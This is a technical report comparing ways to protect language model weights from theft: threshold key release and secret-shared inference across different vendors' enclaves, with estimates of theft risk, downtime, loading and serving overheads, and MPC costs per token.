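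These committees would not have survived a flaw in TDX. A TeeDAO committee has 3*t* + 1 members, and *t* + 1 shares rebuild a secret. That means two shares in the committee of four and three in the committee of seven, and the TDX machines held exactly that many in each. To be safe, no type of enclave can hold more than *t* shares. Three types can then hold at most 3*t* shares, so a committee needs at least four types. The test was weaker still if enclaves are counted by vendor, because Intel makes both SGX and TDX.

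TeeDAO added less than 10 percent to the running time of most computation tasks and at most 18 percent to the slowest, logistic regression. These figures are relative to the same kind of MPC without TeeDAO, so they exclude the time MPC itself adds. Xu and colleagues measured them on committees of only TDX machines, using processors with eight virtual cores and no GPUs. The tasks were small, such as encrypting data, finding a shortest path and running a simple neural network.

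CoVault, by De Viti and colleagues, ran two-party MPC across vendors, between an Intel TDX machine and an AMD SEV-SNP machine in Google's cloud. Its main protocol, DualEx, performs a semi-honest computation twice, with the parties' roles reversed the second time, then securely compares the results. Sorting 10,000 numbers took only 8 percent longer than with one semi-honest run, because the two runs used separate cores. With a single core per party, DualEx was still 11 times faster than a fully malicious-secure protocol.

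The drawback is that a malicious party may learn one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question of its choice about the data. A mismatch between the two runs stops the system until someone inspects it. One bit may be acceptable for an occasional database query, but a language model would run the protocol for every token, with the same weights each time. CoVault's method is also designed for sorting and comparing rather than multiplying large matrices.

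As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of a language model secret-shared across different vendors' enclaves, so any speed quoted for the combination is an estimate. *Confidential LLM Inference* ran Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights inside enclaves, without splitting the weights into shares. PUMA ran a language model on shares but did not use enclaves.

### The dealer and the key server

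Many of the faster protocols need a dealer, and an enclave seems a natural place for one. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, Otak. In Otak's first version, an enclave chooses the random mask for the weights, so a thief who breaks that enclave and either of the two computing servers can recover the weights.

The mask for the weights stays the same from token to token, so the thief needs to steal it only once. A dealer that makes keys for function secret sharing is just as sensitive, because it holds the masks on the activations and a compute enclave holds the masked activations. A thief with both can recover the activations on either side of a weight matrix and solve for the matrix.

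The dealer therefore must run on a third vendor's chip. If it uses the same vendor's chip as one of the compute enclaves, a single flaw exposes both the mask and the masked weights. The compute enclaves must also encrypt the messages they send each other, or an operator who has broken only the dealer could read the masked weights from the network.

Otak's final version reduces what the dealer knows. The two servers make the Beaver triples themselves, and only the keys for function secret sharing come from enclaves. Three enclaves from different vendors make these keys jointly, so breaking one enclave does not reveal the masks. The code inside the enclaves is under 1,300 lines, which makes it easier to check. However, Otak assumes semi-honest parties, and Nawaz and colleagues tested it on small image and speech networks.

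Splitting the dealer does not always help. Suppose the compute enclaves are on vendors A and B, and the dealer is split over A, B and C so that it survives one break. A thief who breaks A and C controls two of the dealer's three parts and one compute enclave, which is enough to recover the weights. Breaking any two of the three vendors is enough, just as it is with a single dealer on C. A thief must break both A and B only if the two compute enclaves generate all the randomness themselves.

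The keys to the encrypted share files create a similar problem. If one server holds both keys, a thief who breaks into that server and copies the files from storage can add the shares to get the weights. The owner has to keep the keys on separate servers run by different administrators, or protect each key with threshold key release.

### The odds of losing the weights

To illustrate how much these choices matter, suppose each vendor's enclaves have a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of being broken while the model is worth stealing, and that the breaks are independent.

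In threshold key release, let the holders run on vendors A, B and C with a threshold of 2, and the inference enclave on A. The thief gets the weights by breaking A, or by breaking both B and C:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0524, or about 5.2 percent.

Almost all of this risk comes from the inference enclave. The holders add only about 0.2 percentage points, so adding more of them would make little difference.

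With two-party sharing on A and B, the thief has to break both, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25 percent. Three-party sharing that tolerates one break fails if at least two of the three vendors fail:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7 percent.

Two-party sharing with a dealer on C has the same risk, because any two breaks are again enough.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that different vendors' enclaves fail independently. TeeDAO's security proof makes the same assumption, but TEE.fail used the same equipment to extract keys from both Intel and AMD machines. If there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that breaks every vendor's enclaves at once, each risk *p* becomes 0.01 + 0.99*p*.

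| Design | Independent breaks | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold key release, inference on A | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Two-party sharing, no dealer | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Two-party sharing, dealer on C | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Three-party sharing, tolerates one break | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Two-party sharing, if one active break is enough | 9.8% | 10.7% |

The advantage of two-party sharing over threshold key release falls from a factor of 21 to a factor of 5. A common cause of 4.5 percent would reduce it to 2. An owner who already uses two vendors may therefore gain more from removing common causes than from adding a third vendor.

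The last row describes the worst case for a semi-honest protocol, in which a thief who takes over either enclave can extract the weights by deviating from the protocol. This is riskier than threshold key release because the thief now has two enclaves to choose from instead of one. Secret sharing across vendors is worth the overhead only if the protocol withstands a malicious party.

If NVIDIA's GPU protection also has a 5 percent chance of failing, using NVIDIA GPUs in the inference enclave raises the risk of threshold key release to about 10 percent. If both compute enclaves use NVIDIA GPUs, one flaw in those GPUs exposes both sets of shares, and the risk of two-party sharing rises from 0.25 to 5.2 percent. To keep the 0.25 percent figure, the owner has to use accelerators from different makers or compute on CPUs alone.

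The calculation also counts breaks that happen years apart, which would be harmless if the enclaves refreshed their shares in between. To refresh additive shares, two enclaves need only agree on a short random seed and expand it into one random number per weight. One enclave adds these numbers to its shares and the other subtracts them. They must also refresh the shares of the fixed mask, because the mask and the masked weights together reveal the weights. The refresh helps only if the thief has lost access to the first enclave by then, since a thief who is still inside also sees the seed.

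### Keeping the service running

Threshold key release is more available than secret-shared inference. It requires the share holders only when a model starts, so all three can be offline for an hour without interrupting models that are already running. Secret-shared inference requires the compute enclaves for every token, so the model stops if any one of them stops.

Suppose every machine is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With threshold key release, a model in a single inference enclave is down 1 percent of the time, or about 7 hours a month. When it restarts, the chance that fewer than two of the three holders are available is 0.03 percent. With secret-shared inference, a model is down 2 percent of the time, or 14 hours a month, if it needs two compute enclaves, and 3 percent, or 21 hours, if it needs three. The owner can keep spare copies under either design, but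 a spare copy of a secret-shared model needs a machine from every vendor.

A protocol with more parties can continue without one of them. Under the same assumptions, a committee of four that needs only three members would be down 0.06 percent of the time. But it needs four makes of enclave to survive the failure of one, and each extra party adds traffic and another set of shares to store.

A crash also destroys that enclave's shares of the key-value cache. The enclaves must then reprocess the conversation from the beginning, unless they saved checkpoints. Loricae writes checkpoints in the background, but frequent checkpoints still slowed the computation noticeably on a fast local network.

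Security updates interrupt secret-shared inference for longer than they interrupt threshold key release. If a vendor announces a serious flaw in B's enclaves, an owner who uses threshold key release can take holder B offline and continue with A and C. An owner who shares the weights between A and B has to stop the service until B is patched, or deal new shares to another vendor's machines. TeeDAO automates such changes, but it rejects requests while the committee is changing. The change took 5.5 seconds for 1,000 entries, and a large model can have a trillion weights.

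A thief who has broken one compute enclave can also stop the service. Many malicious-secure protocols abort when they detect a false value, which protects the weights but leaves the user without an answer. De Viti and colleagues exclude denial of service from CoVault's guarantees.

### What defeats both designs

Using enclaves from several vendors does not help if they all run the same faulty program. A bug in the code that reads incoming messages could let an attacker into an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave in the same way. In secret-shared inference, a thief who has broken one compute enclave could send malformed messages to the others through its connection to them. TeeDAO's members check one another against a single approved version of the program, which excludes altered copies but gives them all the same bugs. CoVault keeps the parties' software stacks separate but assumes that the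 code inside the enclaves is correct.

Separate teams could realistically write each version of the share holders' program, which is short. An inference protocol is much longer, and its two versions must match exactly in rounding, message order and the use of randomness, or the results will be wrong. The teams would also need separate build systems, because a compromised shared one could insert the same flaw into both versions.

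Neither design prevents theft before the owner has encrypted or split the weights, and each new version of the model creates another opportunity.

Splitting the weights requires one random number per weight, and in practice a program would generate these numbers from a short seed. If that seed leaks or is predictable, a thief can compute one enclave's shares and needs to steal only the other's. The owner should therefore erase the seed as carefully as the wrapping key in threshold key release.

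A user can also copy much of a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers. Nawaz and colleagues state that secure computation alone cannot prevent this, because the system is supposed to deliver those answers. They note that the problem disappears if only the model's owner receives them. A company that sells access has to rely on other measures, such as limiting how much each customer can ask and returning only the chosen tokens instead of complete logits.

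## What does threshold key release cost?

Threshold key release takes time when the share holders release the key, when the inference enclave loads the weights, and while the enclave serves tokens. Only the release involves the threshold. The delays in loading and serving come from running a model in an enclave, so they also occur with a single key server.

### Releasing the key

The holders send very little data. A key share is 32 bytes, and its attestation evidence is a few kilobytes. Signal's SVR3, for example, retrieves secrets from enclaves on Intel, Amazon and AMD hardware. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a phone exchanges 20.7 KB with the Intel enclave, 4.6 KB with the Amazon one and an estimated 4.4 KB with the AMD one, or about 30 KB in total. A weight key would need about the same traffic whatever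 the model's size. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 140 GB, which is more than four million times as much.

The SVR3 exchange took 365 milliseconds on average, with servers spread over several regions. The phone spent 69.3 percent of that time waiting for the servers and 29.9 percent checking their attestation. Most of the waiting came from replication, since each of the three holders is a group of machines that must agree on every request. An Intel server working alone took 1.47 milliseconds.

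SVR3 does not check the phone's hardware, but share holders must check the inference enclave, so key release takes longer. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) attested an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU 100 times, which took 1.16 seconds on average. A real deployment would probably be slower, because their verifier ran on the same host, already had Intel's certificates, and skipped both the explicit verification of Intel's report and any GPU measurements it did not recognise.

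Other measurements vary widely. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a study of how to prove which data centre a machine is in, found that TDX attestation took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on the researchers' own server. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports 8.3 seconds to attest an AMD machine and its GPU, and another 15.6 for the model. It recommends caching the attestation reports, but share holders can't rely on old reports because each release needs a fresh challenge. They can still cache the vendors' certificates. They can also skip attesting the model separately if the owner uses authenticated encryption, because any change to the weight files would then be detected during decryption.

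A release takes between one and ten seconds. The holders work in parallel, so with a threshold of 2 out of 3 the enclave waits only for the second-fastest response. Using a threshold instead of a single key server probably adds a fraction of a second.

The holders are also cheap to run. Connell and colleagues paid about $140 a month for each of their test servers, so three holders without replicas would cost $422 a month.

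### Loading the weights

Loading the weights takes two steps that ordinary inference doesn't need. The enclave decrypts the weight files with the data key, and the GPU driver then encrypts the weights again before sending them to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of both steps on a server with NVIDIA B200 GPUs. One processor core can decrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and the protected link carries about 10 GB per second to each GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 receives 55.5 GB per second without protection.

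The 140 GB model fits on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB and just fits on eight B300s. The times below assume the measured speeds and that all eight GPUs load in parallel.

| Step | 140 GB, one GPU | 2 TB, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the files, one core per GPU | 10 s | 18 s |
| Protected transfer to the GPUs | 14 s | 25 s |
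| Both steps, one after the other | 24 s | 43 s |
| Unprotected transfer, for comparison | 2.5 s | 4.5 s |

Encryption adds about 22 seconds to the smaller load and 39 to the larger one. The enclave can avoid much of this delay by decrypting one part of the model while it transfers another. If the files come from storage over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection, the smaller model takes almost 2 minutes to arrive and the larger takes 27. Decryption and transfer can then keep up with the incoming data, so encryption adds almost nothing to the total time.

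Over a week of operation, 24 seconds is 0.004 percent of the server's time, and 43 seconds is 0.007 percent. A server that restarts every day spends only 0.03 percent of its time loading the smaller model, and one that runs for a single hour to meet a peak in demand spends 0.7 percent.

These figures assume software that uses the link well, which standard software does not. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model of 59 GiB (63 GB), into a confidential B300. The default loader of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took 287 seconds, while their own loader took 8.4 seconds. At the same rates, the 140 GB model would take 10.6 minutes, or 18 percent of an hour, with the default loader and 18 seconds with theirs. Encryption accounts for only part of the difference, because the default loader also reads and prepares the files inefficiently. The 8.4 seconds is also a best case, because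 it excludes the roughly 5 seconds needed to open the loader's connections to the GPU.

Checking the integrity of the files adds less time. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), loading a model from verified bytes took a median of 6.16 seconds, compared with 5.63 seconds without that check.

### The staging buffer and its replacement

The link is slow because the weights must pass through the bounce buffer, a staging area between the processor and GPU, in encrypted pieces of about half a megabyte. An unprotected GPU instead reads directly from the processor's memory while the processor does other work.

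Encryption is only part of the problem. Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU's secure session uses a single processor core, so extra threads do not help. Using 16 threads cut the transfer rate from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Yin and Wang reached up to 34 GB per second by running several processes, each with its own secure channel, and their loader uses the same idea.

Protection also makes a common optimisation counterproductive. Programmers usually lock data in place in the processor's memory so that the GPU can fetch it faster. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that on a B300, protection cut the transfer speed for locked memory from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. The speed for ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second, which made it faster than locked memory.

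The encrypted connections meant to replace the staging buffer rely on TDISP, a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine check a GPU before admitting it to the machine's protected area. Intel and AMD have designed processor support for TDISP, but Schambach and colleagues noted in June 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support it for its confidential GPUs. If TDISP allowed the link to reach its unprotected speed, transferring 140 GB would take 2.5 seconds instead of 14, though the enclave would still have to decrypt the files.

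### Serving on processors and Hopper GPUs

Once the weights are loaded, the key is no longer needed, and the only remaining overhead is that the enclave slows inference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured this slowdown on CPUs and GPUs.

The paper's processor tests used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on Intel servers with two processors each. On a single processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2 percent and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7 percent. Up to half of the TDX reduction came from running in a virtual machine rather than from the protection. The delay per token rose by less than 20 percent.

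The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors' memory. Traffic between the processors is encrypted, and Intel's enclave software places data poorly across them, so the TDX overhead on two processors rose to 12–24 percent. The model also took longer than the study's target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly human reading speed.

The study's GPU tests used one H100 and only the 7-billion-parameter model. Throughput fell by 4.4 to 7.5 percent, and it fell less with longer prompts and larger batches (more requests handled together). At the cloud prices of the time, a million tokens cost up to twice as much on the confidential GPU as on a CPU when batches were small, and the same at a batch size of 128.

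CPUs are too slow for a large model, whatever they cost. *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025) reports 3.4 tokens per second for a 14-billion-weight model on a CPU under TDX and 69 on an unprotected GPU. The comparison is rough, since the smallest model ran faster inside the enclave than outside it, but a factor of 20 leaves little doubt that the CPU is much slower.

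Later tests on Hopper GPUs found larger losses than the 2025 study. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7 percent for Mistral-7B and 21.1 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Schambach and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H200 and measured an overhead of 63 percent with one request at a time and 35 percent with 64 at a time. The studies used different models, workloads and serving software, and the tests on Blackwell suggest the software matters most.

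### Blackwell and models spread over several GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same B200 server with protection on and off. With serving software adapted to confidential mode, a model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 percent of its throughput on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. With standard software, a small model on a single GPU lost 34 to 39 percent.

NVIDIA and two groups from confidential computing companies tested the newer B300. NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for a 397-billion-weight model on adapted software. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference, ran Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs. With standard vLLM, the delay per token rose by 118 percent for a single request and by 49 percent for 32 simultaneous requests. With adapted software, the increase was as low as 1 percent.

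| Model | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Adapted | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | 4 B200 | Adapted | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | 8 B200 | Adapted | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server | Adapted | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Gemma 4 26B | B300 | Standard | 28% | Yin and Wang |
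| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Standard | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 B300 | Standard | 30–48% | Verma and Drean |

An owner who needs 100 unprotected servers would need 103 confidential ones if each lost 3 percent of its throughput, and 154 if each lost 35 percent. For a large service, adapting the software to reduce this loss is worth far more than any saving on key release.

### Why the overhead falls as the work grows

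The GPU calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode because it does not have to decrypt the weights in its own memory. The delays arise when the CPU and GPU communicate. Each command that starts a calculation on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, standard vLLM issued about 185 of these commands per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to each step.

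Without protection, a step for a batch of 8 requests took 4.51 milliseconds, so the 2.28-millisecond delay made it 50 percent longer. If a larger batch keeps the GPU busy for 15 milliseconds, the same delay adds only 15 percent. Larger models and longer prompts also reduce the percentage increase because they give the GPU more to calculate per command.

Software can also avoid the delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a test program, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

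Another delay occurs when the GPU sends each new token back to the processor. Normally the processor prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait. Adapted software runs the copy in a separate thread so the main program can continue.

Communication between GPUs behaves differently, because a larger batch also means more data to exchange. GPUs that split a model between them have to combine partial results in every layer. Asad and Grunseid found that Blackwell's encrypted links lose 10 to 18 percent of their bandwidth, and that a small message takes 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean measured a similar delay on Hopper, whose links are unencrypted, so encryption may not be the main cause.

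The GPUs exchange most data while they read the prompt, so the percentage loss shrinks as answers get longer. For the MiniMax model on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14 percent with answers of 256 tokens to between 1 and 4 percent with answers of 2,048. Splitting a model over fewer GPUs also reduces the loss. On four GPUs, the same model kept 94 percent of its eight-GPU throughput.

The slowdown is much greater for a model too large for one server. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that traffic between confidential GPU machines has to pass through their CPUs, which limits it to 3 GB per second instead of 40.

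### When the threshold matters in operation

Rapid scaling adds little load to the holders. If the owner starts 100 replicas of the 140 GB model at once, the holders exchange about 3 MB with them, while the storage system has to deliver 14 TB. Signal's Intel enclaves handled about 1,000 recoveries per second on machines with two processor cores. Those recoveries did not involve checking GPU evidence, but a weight owner rarely needs more than a few releases per second. A strict limit on the number of releases is more likely to delay a sudden expansion than slow holders are.

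Frequent switching between models slows serving, mainly because the weights must be loaded each time. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by swapping several models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, a difference the paper attributes mainly to encrypting the weights on their way to the GPU. If each swap also required a new key release, attestation would add at least another second or so. The enclave could avoid this by keeping the data keys of all the models it serves, but a thief who broke in would then get all of them.

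After a crash, users wait for the whole startup, of which key release is a small part. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, an ordinary virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to boot, and a confidential one took longer. On a B300 server, assigning a group of GPUs to a virtual machine takes another 10 to 20 seconds, according to Yin and Wang. An owner who cannot accept the wait can keep a loaded replica in reserve, but this leaves GPUs idle and adds another plaintext copy of the weights to protect.

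An outage of the holders blocks only new starts, so it does the most harm when the inference servers fail at the same time, for example in a power cut. A power cut also permanently erases any shares that holders keep only in memory. Signal protects against this loss by replicating each holder across servers in different places, seven in its production system. To install an update that requires a restart, Signal adds updated servers to the group before removing the old ones.

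A weight owner that loses all the shares can wrap the data key again and deal new shares if it kept an offline copy of that key. Without that copy, it has to encrypt the original weights under a new key and upload them again.

The holders also all depend on the chip vendors. Schambach and colleagues describe how checking a GPU involves asking NVIDIA's online services for the expected measurements and for the status of its certificates. If those services are unreachable, all the holders may refuse to release their key shares at once, whatever the threshold. They can use saved answers instead, but until they refresh them, they may accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has since revoked.

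## What does secret-shared inference cost per token?

Running a large model in a single enclave slows it by a few percent if the serving software suits confidential mode, while secret-shared inference slows it by a factor of thousands. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) cites a top speed of about 150 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA GPUs, or about 7 milliseconds per token. Its working example, a single server with eight GPUs, produces 70 tokens per second, or about 14 milliseconds per token. SIGMA, the fastest secret-sharing system with a published projection, would need almost two minutes per token for a model of that size.

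### Published results and projections

In October 2026, Das and colleagues reported that the largest dense model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. (A dense model uses all its weights for every token.) SIGMA set that record in 2024, up from 7 billion with PUMA in 2023 and 0.34 billion in 2022. No one had broken it since, while the largest ordinary models had passed a trillion weights. A system called FLUTE has run a model with 70 billion weights, but it encrypts only part of the computation.

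The published times are hard to compare. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems and compared all 1,891 pairs on eight conditions, such as the type of adversary, the network and what the reported time includes. Only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, matched on all eight, because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Even those two papers differ on whether the total includes work on the user's device. The trust assumptions conflict in 1,422 of the pairs, so a system that looks faster may just offer weaker protection.

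The audit therefore makes a separate projection for each of four systems, using the conditions in that system's paper. The four are SIGMA, PUMA, BumbleBee (which combines MPC with homomorphic encryption) and NEXUS (which uses homomorphic encryption alone).

| System | Conditions | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two GPU servers and a dealer; time excludes the dealer's work | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB, 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, 4.9 TB of keys |
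| PUMA | Three servers, 20 Gb/s network, whole protocol | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties on CPUs, whole protocol | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS, average over a batch of 32 | Four A100 GPUs | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, single request | Four A100 GPUs | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

BumbleBee and NEXUS keep the model in plaintext on one server, so they would not protect the weights here. The table includes them for comparison, and their results show that homomorphic encryption would not be a more efficient alternative.

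The SIGMA and PUMA rows measure different things. Gupta and colleagues timed SIGMA on 128-token inputs, using two machines with one A6000 GPU each, a 9.4-gigabit link and a 0.05-millisecond round trip. The 38 seconds for the 13-billion-weight model therefore include processing all 128 tokens to produce one new token. PUMA's 164 seconds are the extra time for a second token, excluding the initial reading of the prompt. Dong and colleagues' headline figure for PUMA is just under five minutes for one token from LLaMA-7B.

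The projections are fairly accurate within the range that researchers have measured. Das and colleagues fitted a curve to SIGMA's three smaller models, and its predictions for 13 billion weights were within 8 percent on time, traffic and key size. But a model with 70 billion weights is 5 times as large as any in the data, and one with 405 billion is 31 times as large. A system could run out of memory or need a larger number format before reaching those sizes, which the curve would not predict. The audit treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, with private inference three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

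### Newer measurements with FuseFSS

Ma and colleagues ran LLaMA models with 7 and 8 billion weights on newer hardware, using one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU for each of the two parties.

| Model | Tokens in the pass | Time | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 5.6 s | 69 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 6.5 s | 90 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.2 s | 83 GB |
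| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 7.7 s | 109 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

These times assume semi-honest parties, a dealer and public weights. Hiding the weights would take longer. The times exclude the 4 to 7 seconds the dealer takes to make the keys, and they come from a fast local connection, so a slower network would increase them. On the same hardware, SIGMA took 5 to 22 percent longer.

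In the results for the 8-billion-weight model, time and key size grow linearly with the number of tokens. A pass takes 4.7 seconds plus 0.092 seconds per token, and uses 57 GB of keys plus 1.6 GB per token. If the linear trend holds down to a single token, producing one token would take about 4.8 seconds, of which 4.7 are fixed.

The same line gives a rough estimate for a larger model. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many weights as the 8B version and two and a half times as many layers, each twice as wide, so the time per token should grow fivefold. A pass would then take about 41 seconds plus half a second per token. For 128 tokens, that is about 100 seconds, close to the audit's 115 for SIGMA, although the two estimates start from different GPUs. A single new token would take about 42 seconds, roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times the ordinary 7 to 14 milliseconds.

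### Rounds

Better GPUs can shorten the calculation, but not the time that messages spend travelling. Ma and colleagues estimate the effect of a slower network with a simple formula:

time = calculation + 2 × data sent ÷ bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time.

They do not print the number of rounds, but their other figures imply it. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the calculation takes 1.020 seconds and each party sends 0.891 GB. On a network with 1 GB per second and a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, the projected total is 3.36 seconds. This leaves

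3.36 − 1.020 − 1.782 = 0.558 seconds

for the rounds, or about 1,115 rounds at half a millisecond each. That is 93 per layer. BERT-large has 24 layers, and the same calculation gives about 2,235 rounds, again 93 per layer.

A model with 80 layers, such as Llama 3 70B, would then need about 7,400 rounds for every pass:

| Round trip | Time spent on rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.05 ms | 0.4 s |
| 0.5 ms | 3.7 s |
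| 4 ms | 30 s |

This estimate applies BERT's count to Llama, which has a different architecture. BERT is an encoder, so it reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. Llama also uses a different activation function and a simpler normalisation. Its true count could be somewhat lower or higher.

A longer context and secret weights would both increase the number of rounds. In SIGMA, finding the largest of *k* attention scores takes two rounds for each doubling of *k*, or 14 rounds for 128 tokens and 26 for 8,192. The longer context would add 12 rounds per layer, or almost 1,000 in total. Secret weights would add at most four more per layer, one for each step at which the enclaves multiply by weight matrices.

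Ordinary inference also incurs communication delays. When several GPUs split a model, they have to combine their results after each of the four matrix steps in a layer, which Erdil counts as the main obstacle to faster serving. A model with 80 layers needs 320 of these exchanges per token, but each takes only a few microseconds over the links inside a server, so together they add about a millisecond. Secret sharing needs over twenty times as many exchanges, and each crosses a network.

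Communication rounds limit the speed of a single answer more than the capacity of the service. While one request waits for a message, the enclaves can work on others, and one message can carry the masked values of many users. But each user still waits for every round of every token. At 3.7 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about half an hour even if the calculation took no time.

### Traffic

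The matrix multiplications themselves send surprisingly little. In the three-enclave scheme with overlapping shares, each enclave sends 8 bytes for every output value. One layer of a model shaped like Llama 3 70B has these outputs:

| Matrix | Output values |
|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 |
| Key and value | 1,024 each |
| Attention output | 8,192 |
| Two widening matrices | 28,672 each |
| Narrowing matrix | 8,192 |
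| Total | 83,968 |

Over 80 layers, each enclave sends 83,968 × 80 × 8 bytes, or about 54 MB per token. Sending this takes 43 milliseconds at 10 gigabits per second and about 1 millisecond at 400. Two enclaves that use Beaver triples with a fixed mask send less, about 34 MB each, because they send one number per input value and several of these matrices share an input.

The published totals are far higher, partly because they cover more tokens. SIGMA's projected 58 GB is for a pass over 128 tokens, or about 450 MB per token. The remaining factor of eight comes from operations other than multiplying by the weights. Gupta and colleagues measured 12 GB for Llama 2 7B, of which the activation function, softmax and normalisation accounted for 3.9 GB. Much of the rest probably comes from rounding after multiplications and from the products inside attention.

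PUMA's projected 21 GB for one token is almost 400 times the 54 MB. PUMA compares numbers by working through their bits, which takes much more traffic than function secret sharing, and each activation needs several comparisons. It also looks up the user's token in secret, which an owner who only wants to protect the weights can skip.

The projection itself is probably too high as well. Its figures imply that PUMA's traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, by a factor of ten from 7 to 70 billion. But the traffic depends on the number of activations, and the larger model has only about five to six times as many, which would lower the estimate to 10–14 GB. For BumbleBee, the audit scales traffic with the square root of the model's size, which gives a factor of only about three.

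Bandwidth is therefore a serious limit on a slow connection and a minor one inside a modern data centre. Das and colleagues calculate that moving 18 to 58 GB over a 100-megabit link takes 24 to 77 minutes. At 400 gigabits per second, 58 GB takes 1.2 seconds, and the 450 MB for one more token takes 9 milliseconds.

### Memory

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Stored as 64-bit shares, it takes up 560 GB in each enclave, or 1.12 TB if each enclave holds two of three shares. Two enclaves that use Beaver triples with a fixed mask also need 1.12 TB each while they run, because each must store the masked weights and a share of the mask.

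The plaintext model fits on one B200 GPU, but 1.12 TB of shares need seven, so the owner would have to buy 14 GPUs for two enclaves or 21 for three. These counts exclude the memory for users' conversations. The key-value cache grows in the same way. For an 8,192-token conversation, it takes up 2.7 GB in plaintext, 11 GB as single shares and 21 GB as overlapping ones.

SIGMA needed only 48-bit numbers to match the accuracy of ordinary inference on the Llama 2 models, and using that length would cut the 560 GB to 420 GB. Its GPU version also packs numbers tightly before sending them, which reduced the traffic for BERT-large by 35 percent.

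The extra memory also takes longer to read. According to Erdil's formula, a GPU that serves one request at a time cannot produce a token faster than it can read all the weights. Using sixteen bytes per weight instead of two makes this minimum time eight times as long. Seven GPUs reading in parallel would offset most of this increase. If they also divided the fixed 41 seconds perfectly, which nobody has shown they can do, a token would take about 6 seconds plus the time for the rounds.

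Ordinary server memory is cheaper than GPU memory, and an owner may prefer CPUs so that a flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs can't expose both sets of shares. But SIGMA ran up to ten times faster on GPUs than on CPUs. For Llama 2 7B, the activation function alone took 52 seconds on CPUs with four threads and 2.4 seconds on GPUs.

### One-time keys

Das and colleagues call the size of the dealer's single-use keys a preprocessing wall. For a model with 70 billion weights, SIGMA's keys for one pass would take up 1.4 TB. Sending them would take 19 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, about ten times as long as the pass, or 28 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. For a model with 405 billion weights, the keys would take up 4.9 TB, and sending them would take 65 minutes at the lower speed or 98 seconds at the higher one.

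A well-designed service could probably send much less for each new token. The keys for the 8-billion-weight model took up a fixed 57 GB plus 1.6 GB per token. For the 7-billion-weight model, the fixed part was about 48 GB. This part grows in step with the number of weights, which suggests that it is mostly masks for the weight matrices. FuseFSS discards all its keys after each pass, but enclaves that kept the same masks on the weights would need to receive the fixed part only once.

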